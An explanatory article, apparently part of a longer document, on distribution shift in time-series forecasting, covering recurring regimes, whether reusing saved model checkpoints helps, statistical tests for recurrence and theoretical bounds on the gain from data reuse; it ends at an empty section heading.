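# Distribution shift in time-series forecasting: when earlier regimes can be recognised and reused, and when reuse gives no benefit

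## The forecasting task and the kinds of shift

Time-series forecasting means predicting a quantity's future values from its past ones, such as tomorrow's electricity demand from the past week's. A statistical model or neural network learns the link between past and future from historical records, then uses it to make forecasts as new data arrive. Distribution shift is a change in the statistical behaviour of those data after training. For example, when a lockdown empties offices, heat pumps replace gas boilers, or a large factory closes, a model that matched the old records well begins to make larger errors. Researchers who study data streams, the field where much of the theory comes from, call this concept drift.

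A regime is a stretch of time in which the data follow roughly one distribution and one rule linking past to future. Some shifts bring back an earlier regime, and a copy of the model saved during that regime may then forecast better than the model now in use. The idea goes back to *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996), which describes FLORA3, a program that stored descriptions of earlier rules and tried them again at signs of a change. In the paper's test, where three classification rules took turns, FLORA3 recovered faster than a version without the store once the rules began to repeat. It did worse when the third rule first appeared, because it sometimes reinstated an old rule by mistake.

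### A forecaster for hourly electricity demand

Suppose a grid operator forecasts hourly electricity demand one day ahead, a task that *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) describes as particularly relevant to industry and the electricity market. The operator's neural network takes the last L hourly values (the look-back window) and returns forecasts for the next H hours (the horizon). Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, tested a network on electricity data with L = 168 and H = 24, using a week of past demand to forecast the next day. In symbols, ŷ = f(x; θ), where x holds the 168 past values, ŷ holds the 24 forecasts, and θ holds the parameters learned in training. Each output is a point forecast, which is a single value with no interval around it.

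The usual score is the mean squared error, the average of (ŷ − y)² over the horizon, where y is the true value. A forecast that misses by 1 GW in twelve of the hours and by 3 GW in the other twelve scores (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and the larger misses account for nine tenths of that. Expected squared error is lowest when the forecast is the mean of the values that could follow, so the ideal forecaster under this score returns m(x) = E[y | x], the average future given the look-back window x.

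New data arrive in batches, which are blocks of consecutive observations, and the operator may update the model after each batch. The live model is the forecaster now in use, with all its updates so far. *RG-TTA* (Kumar, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) used batches of 750 observations. For hourly demand, that is a little over 31 days, enough for 559 overlapping pairs of a 168-hour window and the 24 hours after it. Some systems update far more often, such as the one in *Unmix Drift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which updates after every time step.

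True values arrive late, however frequent the updates. The operator cannot fully score a 24-hour forecast issued at midnight until the next midnight. For a horizon of H steps, the newest complete training pair at time t is the one whose forecast began at t − H. Li and colleagues call this delayed feedback. At 720 steps, the longest horizon that Kumar and colleagues tested, the lag would be 30 days for hourly data. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that accuracy worsened as the delay was artificially increased from one step to twice the horizon. The true values for the first few hours of a forecast arrive earlier, and some methods train on them immediately. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, found no consistent advantage in this over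 including the same values in the next look-back window.

### A change in the inputs or a change in the rule

*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines a concept as the joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs and outcomes. This equals P(x) · P(y | x), and either factor can change without the other. P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each outcome is given that input.

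In a simplified version of the demand example, let x be demand at noon and y demand at 18:00 on the same day, and suppose that y is on average 1.10 times x. After a noon value of 50 GW, the right forecast is 55 GW. If noon demand rises to 60 GW in a cold month and the ratio stays the same, P(x) has shifted, but the model's forecast of 66 GW is still right on average. Suppose instead that offices close and the ratio falls to 1.00. Noon demand of 50 GW is now followed by an average of 50 GW at 18:00, but the old model still forecasts 55 GW, and its 5 GW bias adds 25 GW² to the expected squared error. This is a shift in P(y | x), because the same input now requires a different forecast.

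The general argument rests on a standard decomposition of the expected squared error:

E[(y − f(x))²] = E[(f(x) − m(x))²] + E[Var(y | x)]

The second term is noise that no point forecast can remove. The first is the model's error, which is zero for a perfectly fitted model, one with f(x) = m(x) at every input. A change in P(x) only alters how much weight each input gets in the average, so the error of such a model stays zero. It can become nonzero only if P(y | x) changes in a way that moves the mean m(x).

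This argument is limited because real models are not perfectly fitted. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of problems in which the model family contains the true rule, ordinary fitting on old data also converges on the best predictor for the new inputs. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) states that a shift in the inputs becomes a serious problem when the model family does not contain the true rule. If the evening ratio flattens out above 65 GW and the training data has no values that high, a straight line fitted around 50 GW will fail at 70 GW even though the rule never changed. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that such misfit occurs in practice, including in flexible models. An old copy of the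 model would help at 70 GW only if it came from a period that included such values.

When a forecaster's inputs are past values of the same series, the two shifts are also hard to separate by eye. The values it has to predict later become its inputs, so a change in P(y | x) soon changes the inputs too. A monitor can compare inputs immediately, but *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that detecting a change in P(y | x) typically requires the true outcomes, which arrive with the delay described above.

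### Speed, return and variance

The table continues the example. It lists the ratio of 18:00 demand to noon demand over successive weeks, and the 18:00 demand that follows a noon value of 50 GW.

| Kind of shift | Ratio, week by week | Evening demand after 50 GW at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 1.10, 1.10, 1.10, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 55 GW, then 50 GW from the fourth week |
| Gradual | 1.10, 1.10, 1.00, 1.10, 1.00, 1.00 | 55 GW in some weeks, 50 GW in others, until 50 prevails |
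| Continuous | 1.10, 1.09, 1.08, 1.07, 1.06, 1.05 and onward | half a gigawatt less each week, with no level at which it settles |
| Recurring | 1.10, 1.10, 1.00, 1.00, 1.10, 1.10 | 55 GW, then 50 GW, then 55 GW again |
| Variance-only | 1.10 throughout | 55 GW on average throughout, but the standard deviation grows from 1 to 3 GW |

The French lockdown of 2020 is a well-documented sudden shift. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, report that the type of statistical model used by the utility EDF normally had a forecast error of about 1%, which rose to about 5% in the first weeks of lockdown. The daily demand curve changed shape as well as height, and weekdays came to resemble Saturdays. The maximum duration of a sudden shift is a matter of convention, and Webb and colleagues leave it to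 be set for each application. For an operator who updates once a month, a three-day change is sudden.

Papers also disagree on what "gradual" means. Sun, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation for Regressive Analyses on Evolving Data Streams*, use it for a transition in which observations from the old and new regimes alternate, as in the table. Webb and colleagues call that pattern probabilistic drift and reserve "gradual" for change in small steps. "Incremental" drift also has two meanings. For Sun and colleagues, it leads from one regime to another and then stops, whereas *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* describes a single concept that keeps evolving, with no distinct states before and after. Continuous drift is the second kind. It matters for reuse because a series that never settles has no finished regime from which to save a model.

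A variance-only shift changes P(y | x) but not m(x). In the table's last row, the expected squared error of the ideal forecast rises from 1 to 9, and no other point forecast would reduce it. An operator who watches only the error could easily mistake this for a change in the rule.

Recurrence needs a formal condition. Write C(t) for the concept in force at time t, that is, the distribution P(x, y) at that time. An earlier regime has returned if, for some t1 before t2 before t3,

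C(t1) = C(t3) and C(t1) ≠ C(t2).

Without the second half, any period without a shift would count as a recurrence. The times t1 and t3 must also lie inside regimes of some minimum length, as Webb and colleagues require in their definition. Otherwise, a ratio that drifted from 1.10 down to 1.05 and back up would count as recurring the instant it passed 1.10.

This condition does not depend on how fast the change happens. Suárez-Cetrulo, Quintana and Cervantes (2023) treat speed and recurrence as separate properties in *A survey on machine learning for recurring concept drifting data streams*. A recurring change can be sudden, gradual or incremental, and can come at regular or irregular intervals. A ratio that drops overnight may jump back after the holidays, or stay down because the factory has closed for good. A slow change over two months may lead back to last autumn's regime, as the seasons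 do, or to conditions with no precedent. So the operator cannot tell from the shape of a transition whether a saved model will fit what comes after it. The level of demand does not settle this either. French consumption fell again in the energy crisis of 2022, when, according to *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, households and firms made massive savings, but low demand on two occasions does not prove that the same rule applied both times.

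Whether a change counts as a recurrence also depends on the model's inputs. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) gives weekends as an example of recurring drift. But for a network that has a week-long look-back window or takes the day of the week as an input, the difference between Friday and Saturday is part of the rule it learns. A saved model is needed only when the returning condition cannot be inferred from the inputs. Widmer and Kubat called such conditions hidden contexts.

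The formal condition also doesn't quite match what a forecaster needs. It requires exact equality, which is an idealisation, and Widmer and Kubat already expected returning concepts to be similar rather than identical. For point forecasts, only m(x) has to return. If the ratio returns to 1.10 at a higher level of demand, the old model may be exactly right even though C(t1) and C(t3) differ. If calm weeks turn volatile and then calm again, the condition holds, but the old model adds nothing to the point forecast.

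### Four responses

Leaving the model unchanged takes the least effort. It is the right response to a shift whenever m(x) has not changed and the model fits well over the inputs that now occur.

The operator can also adapt the live model with gradient steps. Each step calculates how a small increase in each parameter would change the error on recent data, then moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the error, by an amount scaled by the learning rate. For example, a model with one parameter w forecasts w times noon demand. It starts at w = 1.10, and the true ratio has just fallen to 1.00. When noon demand is 50, the squared error is (50w − 50)², and its slope at w = 1.10 is 2 · 50 · 5 = 500. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the first step lowers w by 0.0001 × 500 = 0.05, to 1.05. The second brings it to 1.025, and after five steps it is about 1.003. A learning rate of 0.00002 would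 close only a tenth of the remaining gap at each step, while 0.0004 would make w alternate between 1.10 and 0.90 indefinitely. Real data are noisy, so a high learning rate also makes the model fit random variation in the latest batch.

Test-time adaptation means updating a trained forecaster during deployment with a few gradient steps on newly observed data, though usage varies. Wang and colleagues reserve the term for methods that freeze the forecaster and update only small correction modules around it, and *DBCM* (2026) does the same. Kumar and colleagues use it for updating the network's own output layer while freezing the layers below it; their standard version takes 20 steps per batch.

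Once w has adapted to 1.003, the live model no longer holds the value 1.10, and it has to learn the old ratio again if that ratio returns. This loss of earlier knowledge through new learning is called forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. A network with many parameters may keep part of what it learned, and some methods protect more of it. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kumar and colleagues combine with their own method, penalises changes to parameters that were important for earlier data. But some forgetting is necessary. *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts* (2024) argues that a system that only accumulates experience loses accuracy when the concept changes, because experience from the old concept misleads it.

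Retraining means fitting the model again from the start, and it is hard to choose which data to use. With 300 days at a ratio of 1.10 followed by 30 days at 1.00, a fit to all the data gives about 1.09, although the current ratio is 1.00. A fit to only the last 30 days reflects the current ratio but has little data. For that reason, Obst and colleagues considered it inadvisable to learn from scratch during the lockdown, and adjusted the pre-lockdown model instead. Retraining is also slow, and the adaptation methods of Kumar and colleagues ran 15 to 30 times faster.

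The last option is to load a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters saved at an earlier time along with their data-scaling settings. The old settings are needed because networks usually work on rescaled inputs. If the average was 50 GW and the standard deviation 5 GW when the operator saved the checkpoint, a value of 60 GW entered the network as +2. Under current settings with an average of 60 GW, the same value would enter as 0, and the network with the old parameters would process a high value as if it were average. To choose a checkpoint, the operator needs a measure of how similar two batches are, and usually a test of the candidate's error on recent data.

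The alternative to reusing a checkpoint is to let the live model keep learning. In the one-parameter example, a checkpoint with w = 1.10 forecasts correctly as soon as the old ratio returns, while the live model, at w = 1.003, is off by almost 5 GW. After five gradient steps, the live model reaches 1.097 and its error falls to about 0.15 GW. Real networks have thousands of adjustable parameters and noisy data, so they recover less neatly, but the checkpoint's value still depends on how long recovery takes.

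## Testing whether earlier regimes return

A store of checkpoints can help only if earlier regimes return, and the operator can check this on historical data before building one. The test has five steps: choose a segment length, cut the record into segments, compare each segment with earlier ones except the one immediately before it, count the returns, and compare that count with the number expected from a series without recurrence. The last step is needed because most series produce some apparent returns by chance.

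### Choosing and comparing segments

A segment has to be long enough to estimate the rule and short enough to lie within one regime. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (2026), a theoretical study of a mean that jumps between a few recurring values, points out that observations from a short, undetected regime can become mixed with those around them. Suppose the ratio of 18:00 to noon demand is 1.10, falls to 1.00 while a factory closes for a month, and then recovers. A three-month segment that includes the closure would average about 1.07, which matches neither regime. Calendar months can also differ simply because some have four Sundays and others five, whereas four-week segments always have four. The test is worth repeating at several segment lengths, because a count that holds at only one length probably results from where the cuts happen to fall.

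The operator can also let an algorithm divide the series. Change point detection finds when a series changes. State detection also gives similar stretches the same label, so only it can show that an earlier regime has returned. *TSB-SEG* (Chavelli, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 algorithms for the two tasks on 592 series, many of them from human activity and industrial machines. The best state-detection method, CLaP, finds the boundaries first and then groups the segments. It scored 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.71 when told the true number of states. Labelling was less accurate than boundary detection where states recur. On pump data with many recurring states, the label score was typically 0.18 below the boundary score, so an operator should check the matched segments before relying on them.

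The number of regimes is often uncertain. *Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models* (2018) fits models to growth in US GDP per capita from 1960 to 2014. When the variance may differ between regimes, one standard criterion selects two regimes, while another criterion and a formal test select three. This matters when testing for returns, because if one regime is split into two, a period that was counted as a return can become the first appearance of a new regime.

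The comparison should leave out whatever a single model already handles. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* does this by starting from a previously learned baseline predictor, so that only a recurring offset has to be estimated. The operator would fit one model with a look-back window and calendar inputs, compute its errors on held-out data, and compare those errors across segments. Chavelli and colleagues note that a detector based only on the mean misses changes in variance. Missing them is an advantage when only point forecasts matter.

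Two segments count as the same regime if they differ by no more than chance would explain. In the earlier example, evening demand after 50 GW at noon had a standard deviation of 1 GW, so the ratio on a single day has a standard deviation of 0.02. This falls to 0.02/√30 ≈ 0.0037 for an average over 30 independent days, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0037 ≈ 0.005. Two months from the same regime will differ by less than 0.01 about 95% of the time. Real errors persist from day to day, so the threshold should be larger than 0.01. The operator can estimate it by splitting periods with no visible change in half and comparing the halves.

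*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), which studies language models that take their own output as input, gives a formula that can be used to count returns. Its recurrence rate is the share of all pairs of points that are within a distance ε of each other and more than τ steps apart. The gap τ excludes neighbouring points, but the operator must also require a different regime between the two points, as the formal condition for recurrence does. Consecutive segments in a returned regime count as one return, because they give the operator one occasion to load a checkpoint.

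### What a series without recurrence would give

*Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) describes the usual way to test a count of returns like this one. The analyst states a null hypothesis about the data, generates many artificial series (surrogates) that satisfy it but otherwise resemble the original, and computes the same statistic on each to see whether the original stands out. According to *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015), each surrogate should be as long as the original. *Chaotic and stochastic processes in the accretion flows* (2015), an astronomy paper, typically uses a hundred surrogates. If 3 surrogates out of 100 have at least as many returns as the real series, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04.

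Choosing the null hypothesis is harder. *Investigating Non-linear and Stochastic Hard X-ray Variability of Active Galactic Nuclei* (2022) uses three kinds of surrogate. One shuffles the values, one keeps the power spectrum (the strength of each cycle in the data), and one keeps both the spectrum and the distribution of values. None of them is quite a series without recurrence. Shuffling whole segments keeps the returning regimes and makes them come back more often, because it breaks long regimes into pieces. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* warns that shuffled data can look recurrent too. Surrogates that keep the spectrum also keep the annual cycle, so they can be used to test whether anything returns beyond the regular cycles, but the test would miss the return of the seasons.

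Two simulated series fit the purpose better. In the first, a random walk, each segment's level equals the previous one plus a random step about as large as the real changes between segments. This series has no regimes, yet it often returns close to earlier levels. With normally distributed steps, the third level is closer to the first than to the second about 35% of the time. The second simulation keeps the real dates of change but draws a new level at each one, which suits series with sudden shifts.

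The augmented Dickey–Fuller test gives a quick indication of whether a random walk is plausible. Its null hypothesis is that the series behaves like one, so a high p-value means that the data do not rule this out. *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* (2026), which concerns forecasters that look up similar past patterns, recommends this test before deployment, together with the share of new patterns that never occurred in the training data. Its argument rests on an upper bound for the squared error of such a lookup:

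E[(ŷ − y)²] ≤ R + 4B² · E[D] + 4B² · δ

R is the error that remains even when the forecaster knows exactly what usually follows each pattern. D measures how far the distribution of what follows a pattern has changed since training, δ is the share of patterns that have not occurred before, and B is a limit on the size of the target values. If every pattern has occurred before, δ is zero, but the term containing D remains, because something different may now follow a familiar pattern. The bound does not compare lookup with an ordinary forecaster, so a low value does not prove that reuse helps.

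The result of a surrogate test applies only to the null hypothesis it used, as *Surrogate time series* emphasises. For example, a series without separate regimes would also differ from a random walk if it kept returning to one long-run average. Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that it is true, as *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (2024) cautions. The operator can check whether the test is sensitive enough by planting returns to earlier regimes in the data. *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts* builds its synthetic streams this way, with each concept occurring three times. If the test misses planted returns, a low count on the real series is only weak evidence that its regimes rarely return.

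### The preliminary study behind SimReuse

Majidi, Khomh and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps*, looked for recurrence in five real series before building SimReuse, a tool that reloads earlier models to reduce retraining. Their study covers the first four steps of the test but does not compare the five series with one that has no recurrence.

They took the segment length from the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between a series and itself shifted by some lag. They averaged each series by day, computed the autocorrelation for every lag up to half the record, and chose the highest peak between 14 days and nine months. They accepted a shorter lag only if that range had no peak. This gave 14 days for electricity prices in New South Wales and electricity consumption in Zurich, 7 days for the oil temperature of a transformer, 15 days for air temperature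 in Germany, and 258 trading days for the Indian stock index NIFTY-50. The first three series have the "weekly or biweekly" patterns that the paper reports in 60% of its datasets.

Those labels are doubtful. A weekly cycle also produces peaks at 14, 21 and 28 days, and the rule ignores the peak at 7 days whenever it finds a later one, so the two biweekly patterns may be weekly. The oil temperature was labelled weekly, but a regular weekly cycle should also have produced a peak at 14 days, which the rule would have chosen. The length of a cycle also does not show how long a regime lasts. The first version of *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps* (2024) used 31-day segments for four of the series, a length chosen by inspecting plots and by retraining models at lengths from 5 to 90 days.

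A deployed system has to choose a model before the new segment arrives, so Majidi and colleagues forecast that segment and compared the forecast with earlier segments. They made one forecast by assuming that the next segment would have the same distribution as the latest, and another by exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past values in which older values count for less. They measured similarity by Wasserstein distance (how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other) and by total variation distance (how much probability the two distributions assign differently). An operator running a historical test already has the real segment and does not need the forecast.

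The table gives the range over the four combinations of forecast and distance. The last column is calculated from the record lengths.

| Series | Record | Segment length | Segments similar to a non-adjacent earlier one | Expected if segments come in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity price, New South Wales | June 1996 to December 1998 | 14 days | 63–82% | 91% |
| Electricity consumption, Zurich | 2020 | 14 days | 46–69% | 81% |
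| Transformer oil temperature | July 2016 to June 2018 | 7 days | 67–94% | 94% |
| Air temperature, Germany | 2020 | 15 days | 50–70% | 80% |
| NIFTY-50 closing price | 2008 to 2020 | 258 trading days | 41–66% | 67% |

The paper gives no numerical threshold for "similar". Its method finds the nearest earlier segment, and a segment appears to count as similar to a non-adjacent one whenever that nearest segment is not the one just before it. The paper's first version supports this reading, because its tables list exactly one earlier month for each similar month, and they list five of the twelve weather months, which agrees with the reported share of 0.41. Under such a rule, even the hottest fortnight on record has a "similar" predecessor, because some earlier fortnight has to be the nearest.

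High shares therefore need no recurrence at all. Suppose the n segments are independent random draws, no two of them alike. The k-th segment has k − 1 predecessors, each equally likely to be the nearest, so the nearest is its immediate neighbour with a probability of only 1/(k − 1). The expected share of segments with a non-adjacent nearest predecessor is

(n − 1 − H)/n, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1).

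For the 26 segments of the Zurich series, H is 3.8 and the share is 81%. None of the twenty reported shares exceeds the value for random order, and most are well below it, as expected when neighbouring segments resemble each other.

In the figures, a segment's nearest match often lies further back than the segment just before it, which is a reason to test reuse. But the nearest match may not be close, and a different regime may not have come in between. The distances also compare only the distribution of the target, so the rule linking past to future may have been different.

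### Cycles that one model can represent

A test on raw hourly demand would find earlier regimes returning every day and every week, but none of these returns would justify saving a checkpoint, because a single network with a week-long window or a calendar input already learns the daily and weekly patterns. Separate models for weekdays and weekends would each have less training data and no extra information. The same applies to public holidays if the model has a holiday input, and to cold spells if it has a temperature input.

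A strong cycle therefore does not justify keeping a store of earlier regimes. *QuitoBench* (2026) measures the strength of seasonality by splitting a series into a trend, a seasonal part and a remainder, and labels it high when the value exceeds 0.4. A high value mostly means that the series has a lot of regular structure that one model with the right inputs can use. For example, *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) describes the San Francisco road traffic series as nearly periodic, with a stable relation between inputs and target, and leaves it out of its experiments.

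The operator can count returns to earlier regimes first in the raw series, then in the errors of a single model that has calendar inputs and a window at least as long as the cycle. Returns that appear only in the first count need no checkpoint. Annual cycles are harder because they don't fit in a week-long window. The day of the year can be an input, but the model needs several years of data to separate the effect of the date from the peculiarities of one year.

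### The length of the record

A record of n years contains each season n times, so it can show at most n − 1 annual returns of that season. Two of the five series in the SimReuse study cover only 2020, so their matches cannot be annual returns. In the study's first version, for example, November 2020 matched March, and October matched April or May, depending on the distance and the forecast. Average temperatures in March and November are similar, but temperatures rise during March and fall during November. Even after two weeks with the same temperatures, one in each month, the best forecast for the following week may well differ.

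Many standard test series are short. According to *The Forecast After the Forecast* (2026), the common weather series covers one year, the transformer series two and the electricity series three. To study drift, *Black-Mamba* (2026) used weather observations from 2003 to April 2026, long enough for a yearly pattern to return more than twenty times. If an energy crisis comes once in ten years, three years of data will probably contain at most one, which is too few to test whether a rule learned in one crisis holds in the next.

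### A worked count

The electricity series has 26,304 hourly values from 2012 to 2014, or 36 monthly batches of about 731 hours. Suppose an operator with a series of that length computes each month's ratio of 18:00 to noon demand, corrected for the day of the week and the season. The ratios below are hypothetical, and two months match if their ratios differ by less than 0.01.

| Months | Ratio | Status | Months in which a checkpoint could help |
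|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1.10 | new | 0 |
| 5–6 | 1.00 | new | 0 |
| 7–9 | 1.10 | return, during initial training | 0 |
| 10–14 | 1.00 | return | 4 |
| 15 | 1.10 | return, for one month | 0 |
| 16–21 | 1.05 | new | 0 |
| 22–27 | 1.10 | return | 5 |
| 28–33 | 0.95 | new | 0 |
| 34–36 | 1.00 | return | 2 |

Of the 36 months, 28 (78%) match an earlier month other than the one immediately before. But ten of these match only a month in the same unbroken stretch of a regime, as month 4 does with month 1, so they are not returns. The other 18 months match an earlier month with a different regime in between, and they form five returns.

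Chance alone would produce some of these returns. If the levels of the nine stretches were drawn at random between 0.90 and 1.15, the probability that any two lie within 0.01 of each other would be about 0.02/0.25 = 0.08. The ninth stretch has seven non-adjacent predecessors, so it would match at least one of them with a probability of about 1 − 0.92⁷ = 0.44. Adding up these probabilities from the third stretch to the ninth gives about 1.9 expected returns, and five would be rare. If the levels were instead drawn between 0.95 and 1.10, the lowest and highest in the table, the expected number would rise to nearly three, and five would be weaker evidence.

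Only three of the five returns are usable. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025), a method for recurring drift, uses the first 25% of each series for initial training and the rest for online forecasting. With that split, the return in months 7 to 9 falls within the nine months of training. The operator also has to wait for a complete batch before comparing it with earlier ones, so the first month of every return passes before a checkpoint can be loaded. This rules out the return in month 15, which lasts only one month. In the three remaining returns, a checkpoint could help in 4 + 5 + 2 = 11 of the 27 months of forecasting.

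Weekly batches would shorten the wait to one week each time a regime returns. But a seven-day average is noisier than a thirty-day one, so the matching threshold would have to double to about 0.02, and more matches would be due to chance.

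## How much reuse can gain at best

*Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, an October 2026 paper by Tomer Gafni, Garud Iyengar and Assaf Zeevi, works out how much error reuse can remove for a noisy mean that jumps between a few recurring levels. Counting the months in which a checkpoint could help does not measure this reduction.

The series has T observations, and its mean changes S times among M different levels. Each observation is the current mean plus independent noise of size σ. The learner forecasts the mean before each observation arrives, and its total error is the sum of the absolute errors over all T steps. The learner is given σ, but not the levels, the dates of the changes, or T, S and M.

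### Starting afresh and pooling

An average of n observations misses the true mean by about σ/√n. After a fresh start, the first forecasts miss by about σ and the hundredth by about σ/10, and the errors over N steps add up to roughly σ√N, ignoring a constant factor. A forecaster that starts afresh after every change pays this in each of about S segments of length T/S. A forecaster that recognises each level and pools all earlier observations of it pays only M times, once for each level, over T/M steps:

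- without reuse: S · σ√(T/S) = σ√(ST)
- with perfect reuse: M · σ√(T/M) = σ√(MT)

Perfect reuse therefore divides the error by √(S/M). The hypothetical 36-month record in the previous section has nine stretches and four levels, so the factor is √(9/4) = 1.5. The absolute gain is tiny because a single ratio is so easy to learn that an old estimate of it helps little. The daily ratio of evening to noon demand has a standard deviation of 0.02, which is 1 GW of daily noise at a noon demand of 50 GW. The average error is about 0.09 GW without reuse and 0.06 GW with it. A model with more to relearn has more to gain. According to the paper, both errors grow by a factor of √d for a mean with d components, while their ratio stays the same.

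### The cost of detecting changes

Both calculations assume that the forecaster knows when the mean changes. In practice it has to find out from the data. Telling a shift of size Δ from noise takes about (σ²/Δ²) · log(T/S) observations, and each forecast in the meantime misses by about Δ, so one change costs about (σ²/Δ) · log(T/S). The paper proves a lower bound on the worst-case error of any method:

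total error ≳ max{ (σ²/Δ) · S · log(T/S), σ√(MT) }

Here Δ is the smallest gap between two levels, and ≳ means "at least, up to a constant factor". The proof considers two easier problems. In the first, the learner knows the levels and their order, but not the exact date of each change. Reacting to weak evidence causes errors if the change comes late, while waiting for stronger evidence causes errors if it comes early. In the second, the learner knows every date and has to estimate the M levels. Extra information cannot make the problem harder, so a learner without it must have at least as much error as in the harder of these two problems.

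The table uses T = 10,000 and σ = Δ = 1 and omits constants. The last column is the error without reuse divided by the larger of the two terms in the bound.

| Changes S | Levels M | Without reuse | Perfect reuse | Detecting changes | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 316 | 200 | 69 | 1.6 times |
| 35 | 4 | 592 | 200 | 198 | 3.0 times |
| 100 | 4 | 1,000 | 200 | 460 | 2.2 times |
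| 100 | 25 | 1,000 | 500 | 460 | 2.0 times |
| 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 707 | 460 | 1.4 times |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 460 | none |

With 100 changes among four levels, pooling alone would cut the error from 1,000 to 200, a factor of 5. But detecting the changes adds about 460 to the error with or without pooling, which reduces the largest possible gain to a factor of about 2.2. As the number of levels M approaches the number of changes S, levels rarely recur and the gain disappears.

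More frequent changes increase the gain from reuse only up to a point, because the error without reuse grows with √S, while the error added by detection grows almost in proportion to S. With four levels, the gain in the table peaks at about 35 changes. In general, a method can reach the perfect-reuse rate only if S grows no faster than about √T. When S grows at that rate and M is fixed, the error grows as T^(3/4) without reuse and as T^(1/2) with it, apart from logarithmic factors.

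These numbers show how the losses grow, but they don't predict actual errors. With the constants from the proof included, the guaranteed bound on the loss from detection in the example is about 25 instead of 460.

The bound also concerns abrupt changes of a mean, not neural forecasters. A neural network may have thousands of parameters to relearn, and inputs such as temperature or the date can indicate a change before it shows in the errors. Delayed feedback, by contrast, adds error that reuse cannot remove, because if each forecast is for H steps ahead, the operator has already issued H forecasts when the mean changes. With H = 24, the 100 changes in the example would add as much as 2,400 to the total error, more than the table's total error without reuse.

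### A smaller gain under squared error

The result above is for absolute error, but the operator's score is squared error, for which reuse matters less. The expected squared error of an average of n observations is σ²/n, and over N steps these errors add up to only about σ² · log N. In *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026) proved that a method that restarts after each detected change and never reuses anything has a total squared error of at most about σ²(S + 1) · log T, if the jumps are bounded in size. They also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case when levels need not return.

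When levels do return, reuse reduces the loss from learning them but not the loss from detecting changes. In the example with 100 changes and four levels, learning every segment afresh adds about 100 · log 100 = 460 to the loss, while perfect pooling adds about 4 · log 2,500 = 31. Detecting changes adds about 460 in both cases. Reuse therefore cuts the total from about 920 to 490, a reduction of a little less than half, even if the number of changes is large compared with M.

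The error due to detection in this calculation comes from a heuristic argument in *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*. The paper does not prove a bound for squared error with returning levels, but a simulation in it is consistent with the argument. Over 262,144 steps and 512 segments, the relative benefit of reuse fell steadily as the exponent applied to the errors rose from 1 to 2, though some benefit remained at 2.

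### An algorithm with a cap on reuse

The paper's algorithm, Exposure-Capped Reuse (ECR), needs to know only the noise level. It stores blocks of old observations instead of model parameters, and works in four steps:

1. **Split the observations.** The odd-numbered ones serve to detect changes and select old blocks, and the even-numbered ones to compute the forecast. This prevents a block's random noise from affecting both its selection and the forecast.
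2. **Detect changes.** For every possible date since the last restart, the algorithm compares the average before it with the average after it. It multiplies the difference by √(n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂))/σ, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observations on the two sides. If the largest result exceeds a threshold, the algorithm stores the finished stretch as a block and starts a new one.
3. **Test compatibility.** It compares the average of the current block with that of each stored block in the same way, and accepts the blocks that are close enough.
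4. **Forecast and count.** The forecast is the average of the current block and all accepted blocks still below the cap. Each use adds 1/W to a block's exposure, where W is the number of observations in the average. Once the exposure reaches 4, the algorithm retires the block. If W is 500, that happens after 2,000 forecasts.

The paper proves that this algorithm achieves the perfect-reuse rate, up to logarithmic factors, if S grows no faster than about √T. But the thresholds in the proof are very cautious. In the example with σ = Δ = 1 and segments of 100 steps, the detection statistic for the first change would typically reach about 5 before the mean changes again, below the threshold of about 6.4, so the algorithm would miss most such changes. In the main simulations, the levels are at least six standard deviations apart, the detection threshold is about half its theoretical value, and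 the compatibility threshold is about one eleventh of its theoretical value. These settings come from separate pilot runs.

A missed change also makes later ones harder to find. Suppose the mean moves from 0 to 1 unnoticed, and both stretches are equally long. The average since the last restart is then 0.5, so if the mean next moves to 0.5, it doesn't differ from that average. Gafni and colleagues call this endogenous confounding. They prove that their detector, which ECR adopts, limits the loss of contrast, because only weak or brief changes can go undetected for long.

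### When more old data makes forecasts worse

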